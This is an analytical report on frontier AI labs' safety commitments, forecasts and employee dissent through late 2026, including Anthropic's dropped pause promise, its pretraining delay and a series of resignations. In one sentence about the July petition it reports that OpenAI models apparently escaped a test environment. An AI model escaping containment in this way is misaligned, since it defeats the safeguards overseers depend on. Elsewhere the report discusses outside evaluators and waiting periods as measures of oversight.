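The survey covered AI's capabilities, adoption, autonomy, time savings and the chances of finding new work, so it doesn't show whether staff believe Anthropic's warnings about the dangers of AI. Some employees have publicly estimated the odds of human extinction during disputes, but no lab appears to have published a staff survey on the subject.

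The nearest comparison is a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in industry, academia and government. Karanam concludes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that this threat is not one of their main worries. If a similar survey found that lab staff were much more worried, expertise in AI alone would not explain the difference well.

There is also little evidence on whether employees trust their lab's internal channels for reporting concerns. AIWI, a non-profit that campaigns to protect AI employees who speak up, has invited staff at six companies to take an anonymous survey about this. It had published no results by early December 2026 and does not plan to compare companies. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal by the same group, draws on interviews with current and former insiders. Many of them did not know, understand or trust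 their company's reporting system, but people who agree to talk to a whistleblowers' group are probably more worried than their colleagues.

In a survey by Movchan Agency, 82 per cent of "AI workers" said they had not raised a concern about safety, capability or accuracy in a meeting because speaking up felt risky (Mousicos, 2026, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*). Asked why, 42 per cent mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40 per cent fear of losing equity. The second answer fits the theory that unvested shares discourage dissent. But "AI workers" could include people who have never worked at a frontier lab, and a concern about accuracy can be minor. Even in this discontented group, only about a quarter thought their company overstated what its AI could do.

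Labs could survey their own staff about trust, but some employees would give safe answers. *Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns* (Tamme et al., 2026) studied a consulting firm where employees filled in a questionnaire and then discussed the same subjects with an AI interviewer. In 20 to 41 per cent of 44 sessions, depending on what counted as a good rating, the employee gave a good rating but later voiced a serious concern.

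Lab employees can be cautious about attaching their names to their views, even when their leaders agree with them. By late July, 1,134 employees had signed the public statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Of these, 267 withheld their names even though Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist had signed it, though some may simply have wanted privacy.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

Events since early 2025 have mostly supported people who expected rapid progress. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The public and superforecasters (people with exceptional records of predicting world events) underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Most of the superforecasters on the panel described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI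 Panel* (2025) had finished in the top 2 per cent of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who was more bullish than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, again well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
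| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of more than 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | Apparently September 2026, though Todd noted that formal validation could take several years |

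Company leaders' predictions are harder to score because leaders usually make them in speeches and interviews without defining their terms. Todd's rule of thumb is that when they said something would happen in six months, it took six to 18 months. Todd is not a neutral judge, having argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but also admits to having underestimated progress.

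These forecasts are less independent than they look. AI began to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether that would last. Todd's early forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued, so anyone who hedged like this was too low on several measures at once. Company leaders predicted rapid progress and were nearly right, but people who always predict rapid progress will look perceptive whenever it happens. Only a slowdown would show whether they can foresee one. They also had some influence over the result, because they could spend the money their predictions helped to raise on training better models.

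Some forecasters who don't sell AI were about as accurate. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by a group that warns against an AI race, described progress that many readers thought absurdly fast. The group now calculates that events have moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as the scenario described. It expected the largest AI company to have annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, but Anthropic's was about $65 billion that month.

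### Predictions that failed or remain open

Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* collected predictions by Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk, who founded the lab xAI. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark made several more in May 2026, according to AInauten's *AI will help make a Nobel prize-winning discovery within a year*.

| Who and when | Prediction | Position in early December 2026 |
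|---|---|---|
| Musk, late 2024 | AI more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025 | Failed |
| Amodei, January 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027 | Open until the end of 2027 |
| Altman, early 2025 | AGI "probably" before President Trump's term ends | Open until January 2029 |
| Clark, May 2026 | AI helps make a Nobel-winning discovery within 12 months | Open until May 2027 |
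| Clark, May 2026 | Companies run entirely by AI earn millions of dollars within 18 months | Open until November 2027 |
| Clark, May 2026 | AI can design its own successors by the end of 2028 | Open |

Musk's prediction failed by a wide margin. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April 2026, nearly four months after his deadline, the best model on one standard test had an 80 per cent success rate on software tasks that take a skilled person about an hour and a half. Amodei's prediction in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months also failed, since this was not true of the software industry by that September.

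Some of the open predictions may never have a clear result. Altman's depends on what counts as AGI. Clark's first one may take years to settle, because Nobel committees rarely reward a discovery quickly. Even the fast award for AlphaFold came about four years after the breakthrough.

### Why the outside panel expects AGI later

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In April and May 2026 it asked them when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90 per cent of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

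The median expert gave this an 80 per cent chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it happens by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, and experts gave a 25 per cent chance of it happening by 2039. Multiplying the experts' figures by 80 per cent gives an overall chance of roughly 20 per cent by 2039 and 40 per cent by 2050.

The definition explains part of the gap between these dates and the labs' predictions. Amodei's "almost all things" allows exceptions, while a system that fell short in one profession would not meet the panel's standard. But the institute's forecasters have underestimated AI progress before. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

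Progress was again faster than the panel forecast during the 2026 survey. Experts and superforecasters expected the best AI model to manage software tasks of about three and a half hours, with 80 per cent success, by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey closed, testers published a result of three hours and six minutes for Anthropic's Mythos. The panel's record is a good reason to expect AGI earlier than 2050, but not necessarily as early as the labs do, because AI could master mathematics and programming years before the last profession on the list.

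### Capability, benefit and safety

Company leaders' most accurate forecasts have been about what AI can do and how much money it will earn. They have also promised cures, shared abundance and safety, but most of those promises remain untested. Todd found no large effects of AI on economic output or employment so far, which is what most forecasters had expected.

Jobs may provide an early test of company forecasts. In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 businesses that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring. Anthropic itself has been hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff, according to Wilmers and colleagues. Both findings fit the direction of Amodei's warning but fall far short of its scale, and companies that buy Claude are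 not typical employers.

Nobody can yet say whether a lab has kept a promise to develop AI safely. The lack of a catastrophe could mean that the labs have been careful or that their models aren't yet capable of causing one. Rapid progress also makes safety harder to measure. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4.6 model posed very little risk of automating research because it could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. Most of the company's tests of this ability had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, one of whom never directly answered the key question, according to *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. Staff who expect rapid progress might overrate a model's abilities, but they might also underrate them because their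 employer wants to release the model.

This evidence weakens the charge that the labs' visions are hype, in the sense of exaggerating what AI will soon be able to do. A recruit who believed most company leaders in early 2025, and allowed for some delay, would have been better informed than one who trusted superforecasters. The staff survey also makes it harder to argue that people at Anthropic don't believe what the company says about AI's abilities, though it can't show what its leaders privately think.

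Karpf (2026), in *A few notes on the state of AI right now*, accepts that AI is real but calls the promised AI future "vaporware", a term for products announced long before they exist, if they ever do. He complains that the industry uses one name for ordinary software, frontier capabilities and things that are still fictional. This lets a lab's success in mathematics make its promises about curing disease or controlling superintelligence seem more credible. The charge is stronger against promises like these than against the labs' revenue forecasts. Investors who trusted those forecasts have already seen revenue exceed them, but someone who joined Anthropic to make AI safe still has no comparable result to check.

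## How labs decided when safety and staying ahead conflicted

A lab's decisions about precautions that threatened its competitive position are easier to check than its promises about safety. They also reveal more than its leaders' essays, because the lab has to bear the consequences. But labs choose which decisions to announce and write the explanations themselves.

### From near the frontier to the front

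Anthropic's founders wanted to study the most capable models without spurring rivals to build better ones, so they held back the first Claude model in 2022. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, understood from Amodei that the company had a policy of not advancing the frontier. The writer Gwern Branwen got the same impression from talking to Amodei that October. Some employees later said this was a rough priority in those years and that Anthropic had never committed to it.

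In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it presented as better than any competitor's model, and the company has often led since. Critics complain that it never clearly acknowledged a change of policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) now defends being ahead. He argues that a careful lab can improve the whole industry's practices by example, which he calls a "race to the top", and that its example has more influence when it leads. He concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

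Leading brought Anthropic customers but hurt everyone who needed more time to prepare for powerful AI. Anthropic's 2023 pitch deck already promised investors a leading model, so it is hard to argue that fear of rivals gradually wore down an earlier restraint. The company may have been planning to lead while the public and some of its backers still expected it to stay behind other labs.

### The promise to pause

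Anthropic's promise to pause was much more explicit. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, becoming the first company to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. It promised to test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make biological weapons, and to strengthen its safeguards as those abilities grew. If it could not put the required safeguards in place in time, it would stop developing and deploying the model. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks.

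Anthropic dropped this commitment on February 24, 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, shows that Anthropic had already been giving the race argument more weight in the policy. In the 2023 version, Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version allowed it to do so if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Under the 2026 version, Anthropic starts from a lower level of protection and adds the more demanding safeguards only if other companies do too or if it has a clear lead.

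Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons when it announced the change. Its tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, so they made a weak case for others to act. Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Anthropic also thought that no company could meet the highest standards alone. For example, the research organisation RAND had concluded that security able to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". The policy added that if Anthropic slowed down alone, less responsible developers might take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research.

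The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to avoid admitting that a model was dangerous, since the admission could trigger a pause. Under the new one, the company can publish a report concluding that the risk is too high and still go ahead. It promises these reports every three to six months, along with a public list of nonbinding safety goals. It also aims to have independent outsiders review the reports, according to its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in use, including those against chemical and biological weapons.

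Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a promise to pause would have caused a scandal, while publishing a worrying report will not. They are not very alarmed, since they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and the escape clause already allowed it not to. They would rather the company be honest about this than make a promise it would not keep. But they also point out that if no lab can slow down alone without falling behind, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation that would slow every lab.

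Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, is harsher. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she says Anthropic was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. Her criticism does not explain why Anthropic dropped the promise so openly. A company that cared only about its image could have kept the promise, taken credit for it and used the escape clause when needed. By giving up the promise, Anthropic lost the trust of people who had considered it binding, but was free to keep building.

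### OpenAI's clause on risky rivals

OpenAI had made a similar change ten months earlier. Under the 2023 version of its Preparedness Framework, it would not deploy a model that it still rated high-risk after adding safeguards. In April 2025 it revised the framework and said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than that developer.

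OpenAI reasoned that holding back a dangerous system protects people less once another is already available. That is often true, but a second system can still do harm, for instance by helping with a step at which the first one fails. The promise to stay more protective than the rival also sets no fixed minimum for safeguards. If two labs make this promise, each can lower its safeguards a little after the other does, and their safeguards can keep falling without either lab breaking it.

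Google DeepMind had already written in February 2025 that its adoption of some safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted them too. These three labs describe themselves quite differently but set similar conditions, which suggests that the competition they all face mattered more than any one lab's vision.

### Slowing down in November 2026

In contrast, Amodei announced on November 30, 2026 that Anthropic had postponed *pretraining*, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic hits pause on the release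 of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

At the same time, Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safeguards could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. That is only 2 or 3 per cent of its staff but a larger share of the people who build its models. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop the next. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

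The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, estimated that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), who reports the estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The waiting periods would gain more time if labs kept to them throughout the period of rapid progress the group expects.

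| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

In this model, Anthropic's six-week delay to the big training run postpones dangerous AI by only two to three days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of the delay, because its other research continues in the meantime. But Anthropic also delayed the run to improve security. If that stops someone from stealing the model, the delay will have been worth far more than three days.

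The delay does not seem to have cost shareholders much so far. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened, or about $70 billion on a market value of roughly $1 trillion. Nolan also notes that rumours of a breakthrough against encryption circulated that weekend. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly stated that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Amodei had said that the delay was not due to an incident or a credible concern about one. Even so, any company with a model able to find such weaknesses would have a strong reason to guard its weights.

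Anthropic's decision to admit outside evaluators may prove more important than the delay. In the autumn Amodei promised to let them work inside the company with roughly an employee's access, and they have since begun. The February policy had required outside review of a risk report only in narrow circumstances, and Williams and Freund had complained that Anthropic would be assessing itself. The new access creates a risk of leaks and gives people Anthropic does not employ the means to contradict what it says about itself.

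### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

Altman and Brockman published a proposal on the same day as Amodei's essay. They want labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web reported that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Unlike OpenAI's old promise to stop competing with a careful rival, the proposal does not require any lab to stop competing, because all labs would slow down together.

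The suggested measure is *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's uncertainty about the next piece of text is, on average, equivalent to choosing among eight equally likely options, so a lower figure is better. OpenAI published its own models' perplexity results, which labs normally keep private, without any assurance that competitors would do the same.

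On December 4 Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, published Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to collaborate. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Labs held to a perplexity limit could still improve their models through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful behaviour. No lab has yet accepted a binding limit, so the proposal has led OpenAI to disclose some information but has not slowed its work.

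### Zarkesh's letter

A former Anthropic employee had just warned his colleagues that they would find it hard to trust a proposal like OpenAI's. Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, led a research infrastructure team and left in the late summer of 2026. Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, published on November 26 and updated on December 1, argues that a sincere belief in Anthropic's goodness has made the company more willing to take risks. The argument goes roughly like this:

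1. The founders sincerely believed the world would be better off if people who understood AGI's dangers developed it.
2. Anyone who thinks Anthropic is likelier than its rivals to do good has an altruistic reason to keep it ahead.
3. Compromising on safety in order to stay ahead then becomes easier to justify, and any decision that might cost the lead has to clear a very high bar.
4. This justification weakens if rivals can be trusted, so the company has an incentive to think badly of them, especially of Altman and OpenAI.
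5. That low opinion makes it harder to agree with rivals to slow down together.

The middle of this argument matches the calculation in the numerical race example, where a shortcut in testing helps only if the rival is careless enough. Zarkesh adds that the lab's estimate of its rival depends partly on its wish to continue. He thinks individuals face the same pressure. People who see themselves as altruists find it painful to consider that their work may be harmful, and thinking better of a competitor forces them to consider it. He writes that he did not fully appreciate his own motivated reasoning until he left.

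He does believe that Anthropic selects altruistic employees and that Amodei cares immensely about the world. He credits the company with valuable alignment research, important precedents on transparency, and real sacrifices in letting in evaluators, delaying pretraining and moving researchers to safety work. But he thinks it has done more harm than good by speeding up the race, including in China, where developers have trained their models on outputs from Anthropic's models. He also blames its hostility towards competitors and China for holding back cooperation.

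Anthropic justified ending its promise to pause by pointing to what less responsible developers would do with the lead, which fits his account closely. He also cites Anthropic's decision to stop offering *zero data retention*, which it later reversed. Under this arrangement, the company does not store a customer's data, so it has less chance to detect misuse. Anthropic's remark after the White House's accord on AI safety that "you can't do safety from second place" fits even better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Amodei later agreed the company could have handled that episode better.

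The pretraining delay is the clearest evidence against Zarkesh, because Anthropic gave up time without waiting for OpenAI or anyone else. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had read the S-1 as saying that Anthropic would slow down only if the rest of the industry did, and he turned out to be wrong. Kaplan's reply is mixed evidence. Zarkesh had doubted that Anthropic could extend trust to a competitor, and within days Anthropic published its own figures. But he had also predicted that there would be "perfectly reasonable arguments" against almost any mechanism, and that even Anthropic might struggle to separate them from its competitive interests. Kaplan's objections are reasonable, and Zarkesh himself calls perplexity a very rough indicator of harm and allows that OpenAI may have chosen a measure that suits it.

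A single delay may also be consistent with racing. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a LessWrong post, CA23 (2026) infers from Anthropic's behaviour that it plans to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use its lead for alignment research. A lab with this plan would speed up for years and slow down near the end. CA23 doubts that the plan will work, because Anthropic seems likely to have a lead of less than a month.

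Zarkesh saw the high bar for cautious decisions himself, but the company's early strategy predates him. He may also be biased, because someone who gave up a job at Anthropic partly over doubts about its effect on the world has reason to conclude that the doubts were right. An outsider with no such history described something similar in June, which lends his account some support. In *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, the business analyst Thompson (2026) argued that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively. This resembles moral licensing, except that the company can regard the aggressive choice as the good one rather than as a lapse it has earned.

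### What the race argument obliges a lab to do

Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned about superintelligence, wrote *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) on the day of Anthropic's stock market debut. He argues that anyone who builds a technology that threatens everyone, on the grounds that they can do it more safely than the competition, must also do everything in their power to "change the circumstances" that make building it seem necessary. He does not claim to know whether building it on those grounds is moral.

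By that standard, he thinks Anthropic's leaders fail even on their own view of the danger. His example is a September interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. Amodei changed the subject to whether Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned, was mainly worried about Anthropic. A leader who wanted governments to stop the race would presumably have used the question to say how dangerous it was.

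Amodei answers part of this criticism in an essay published 11 days later. He asks for mandatory testing, evaluators inside every frontier lab and a legal limit on recursive self-improvement. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), he also wants to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. These rules would also apply to Anthropic. He still opposes a halt, whereas Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, resuming development only if China seemed determined to race regardless.

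Amodei's case for staying at the frontier depends on rivals copying Anthropic's good practices more than they copy its speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the way Amodei uses recruits to put pressure on rivals, but suspects that candidates sometimes name whatever practice will make them look like a good fit. He mainly objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards better safety, and that its own safety standards are still far too low. Amodei acknowledges in a footnote that his strategy would still work to some extent, though less powerfully, if Anthropic were behind. He doesn't estimate how much extra influence Anthropic gains by leading or how much time is lost as a result.

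In October he answered complaints from Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, by listing decisions that had cost Anthropic money. These included using strict filters against biological misuse, delaying its Mythos model, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and supporting SB 53, a California law on frontier AI. Mowshowitz agrees that the costs were substantial but thinks the company had to make several of these decisions for other reasons.

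### Ordinary commercial pressure

Any company falling behind its competitors might drop an expensive promise, whether or not it believed it was saving the world. Amodei himself explains part of Calvin's list this way, calling Anthropic's work on its own chips and its deals for $500 billion of computing power ordinary business. The table compares how well commercial pressure and Zarkesh's argument explain some of the decisions.

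| Decision | Commercial pressure | Belief in being the safest lab |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic keeps zero data retention | Explains it well, since business customers value privacy | Explains it only if losing those customers would have threatened the lead |
| Anthropic drops the promise to pause | Explains it | Explains it and matches the stated reason |
| OpenAI may adjust safeguards after a rival's release | Explains it | Adds little |
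| Anthropic refuses to sell to companies based in China | Explains it poorly | Fits a low opinion of rivals |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | Explains part of it | Counts against it |

Commercial pressure is enough to explain most of the moves towards more risk, including one at a lab that does not present itself mainly as the safe one. The belief that a pause would hand the lead to someone worse may still have made those moves easier to carry out. Anthropic has hired many people because they worry about AI, and telling them this gave them a reason they could accept. They would probably have objected more if their leaders had said that the old promise was bad for revenue. Without the leaders' private messages from the time, outsiders cannot tell whether this was also the leaders' own reason.

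Commercial motives could also explain the delay. It came after prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic. One critic, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Anthropic recruits on its reputation for caution, so it had good reason to repair that reputation. It could also use the chips set aside for the training run to serve customers or do other research in the meantime. But Anthropic's leaders could not have known that the shares would rise, and holding back its next model is a risky way to improve a company's image when its valuation depends on rapid growth.

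If Anthropic decides in January to extend the delay, that decision will be harder to explain on commercial grounds. By then investors will have had time to work out what the delay costs, and OpenAI or Google may have released something better.

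## When employees objected: resignations, letters and dismissals

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of several labs signed a public petition asking for a slower pace, four months before Amodei announced Anthropic's delay. In September a researcher resigned from Anthropic in a post that drew over 100 million views, and a few weeks later OpenAI fired three safety researchers, who deny wrongdoing. Cases like these are the most direct evidence of how a lab's mission affects dissent, but they cover only people who spoke up, because employees who keep their doubts to themselves leave no record.

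### The revolt that brought Altman back

The largest revolt by a lab's staff was in defence of its chief executive. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board removed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Three senior researchers told associates that night that they had resigned, according to Victor and Efrati in *Three Senior OpenAI Researchers Resign as Crisis Deepens*. They included Jakub Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist, and Aleksander Madry, who led a team that evaluated risks from AI. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them all jobs, unless the directors resigned. Sutskever signed too, although he had voted to remove Altman. The board gave in after five days under pressure from employees and investors, according to Fortune (2025).

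Both sides appealed to OpenAI's mission. In their letter, the employees accused the directors of not caring about it and complained that the board had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". The board's position was defensible, because a non-profit whose first duty is to humanity could decide that humanity would be better off without the company. Most employees seem to have thought that the company was necessary to the mission.

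The employees who signed the letter also had money at stake. Investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, roughly three times its valuation early that year, and the sale might have fallen through. Microsoft's offer to hire them made threatening to leave less risky, and once nine in ten colleagues had signed, refusing was probably harder than signing. So we can't tell how much the mission mattered to them. No group with a safety complaint has made a comparable threat.

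### Leaving OpenAI in 2024

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. The agreement also barred signers from mentioning that it existed.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI since 2022, left in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, although he expected to lose shares that made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. In May, Vox reported that a clause in OpenAI's exit terms let the company cancel the vested equity of departing employees who did not sign. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the clause and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity.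 Vox then published company documents that contained the clause and Altman's signature. OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from their agreements, and Kokotajlo kept his shares.

The clause could have silenced people even if OpenAI never used it. Someone with $2 million in vested shares who saw a one-in-four chance of losing them if she refused to sign would have faced an expected loss of $500,000 for keeping her right to criticise the company. She might well have signed, and nobody outside would have known she had any criticism to make.

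That July, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of the company's severance agreements had also included non-disparagement clauses, though it had never tied them to vested equity. He said Anthropic was removing the clauses because they conflicted with its mission, and that it would not enforce the old ones against anyone with a safety concern.

When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that he had been disagreeing with its leaders about the company's priorities for some time. OpenAI had promised his safety team a fifth of the computing power it then had, but he said the team had struggled to get what it needed. OpenAI dissolved the team when he and Sutskever left. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the staff who worked on long-term risks had left by August. He also described a "chilling effect" on those still trying to publish research on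 the risks of AGI, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over the publication of such research.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about advanced AI, as Burga (2024) reported in *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public*. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. The signers asked labs to stop using non-disparagement agreements to block criticism about risks, to give employees an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish employees who went public after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws would not help much, because those laws mostly cover illegal conduct and many of the dangers they feared were legal.

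### Resignations and a petition in 2026

Public criticism from inside Anthropic was rare until 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led its research on safeguards, resigned on February 9 with a two-page letter warning that "the world is in peril". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes him saying he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Two weeks later, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but Sharma had named no particular decision, so it is impossible to tell whether he had this one in mind.

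Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counts at least four senior people who publicly quit OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI around then. Some objected to ordinary products. Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT. OpenAI also fired a safety executive who had opposed releasing AI erotica, according to a news digest from the radio station KFGO. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". People can object to advertising or erotica without having a vision of transformative AI, so these cases are weak evidence of such a vision's effects.

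In the July petition, employees of several labs asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, after OpenAI models had reportedly escaped from a test environment (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). More than 1,300 had signed by September. Most of them took little risk, since some of their leaders had also signed and they were asking the government to act rather than demanding that their own employer stop first.

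Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, saying that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. He had worked on pretraining at OpenAI from 2023 until May 2026, when he moved to Anthropic, which he considered more cautious. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces his post, in which he wrote that people at Anthropic understood the stakes but believed that "no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". He called this a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch "from a private company's Slack".

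He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he expected that the pressure to race would make it cut corners later. He also said there sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pressing on. Zarkesh made much the same complaint two months later.

New York Magazine interviewed Coxon and seven other people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and Huxiu summarised the interviews in October. Coxon told the magazine he made up his mind after talking to Anthropic's head of research about the company's plans for the coming year. Some of the people he spoke to no longer expected governments to regulate in time and had even less hope of international cooperation. He had assumed that all of society would take AI seriously as superintelligence approached.

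Three of Coxon's former colleagues backed him publicly while still working at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger made his remark about AI killing all humans in reply to Coxon's post. Joe Benton, a safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Samuel Marks, who leads a team at the company, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, 2026). Hubinger also defended the company, saying that it was "trying its best" and that the risk from current models was low (The Straits Times, *'They're playing with our lives'*, 2026).

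Politicians in both main US parties and several in Britain responded within about two days. Timing had more to do with this than Coxon's seniority or evidence. Leike's similar post in 2024 drew 6.1 million views and Sharma's letter roughly a million. Lichtenberg points out that public opinion had turned against data centres in the meantime, and that a claim can spread because people keep seeing it, whether or not it is true.

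### OpenAI's autumn

David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned in early October after three and a half years. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he criticised OpenAI's practice of releasing a product, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards, an approach he said "guarantees periodic failures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power stations, which have layers of protection so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster.

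Robinson called his former colleagues smart and hard-working, but thought a company rushing from one launch to the next could not take enough care. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. That week it also cancelled the launch of a model that had failed the company's own safety tests (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). OpenAI's checks could therefore still stop a product, but this doesn't answer Robinson's complaint that the company relied on catching problems late.

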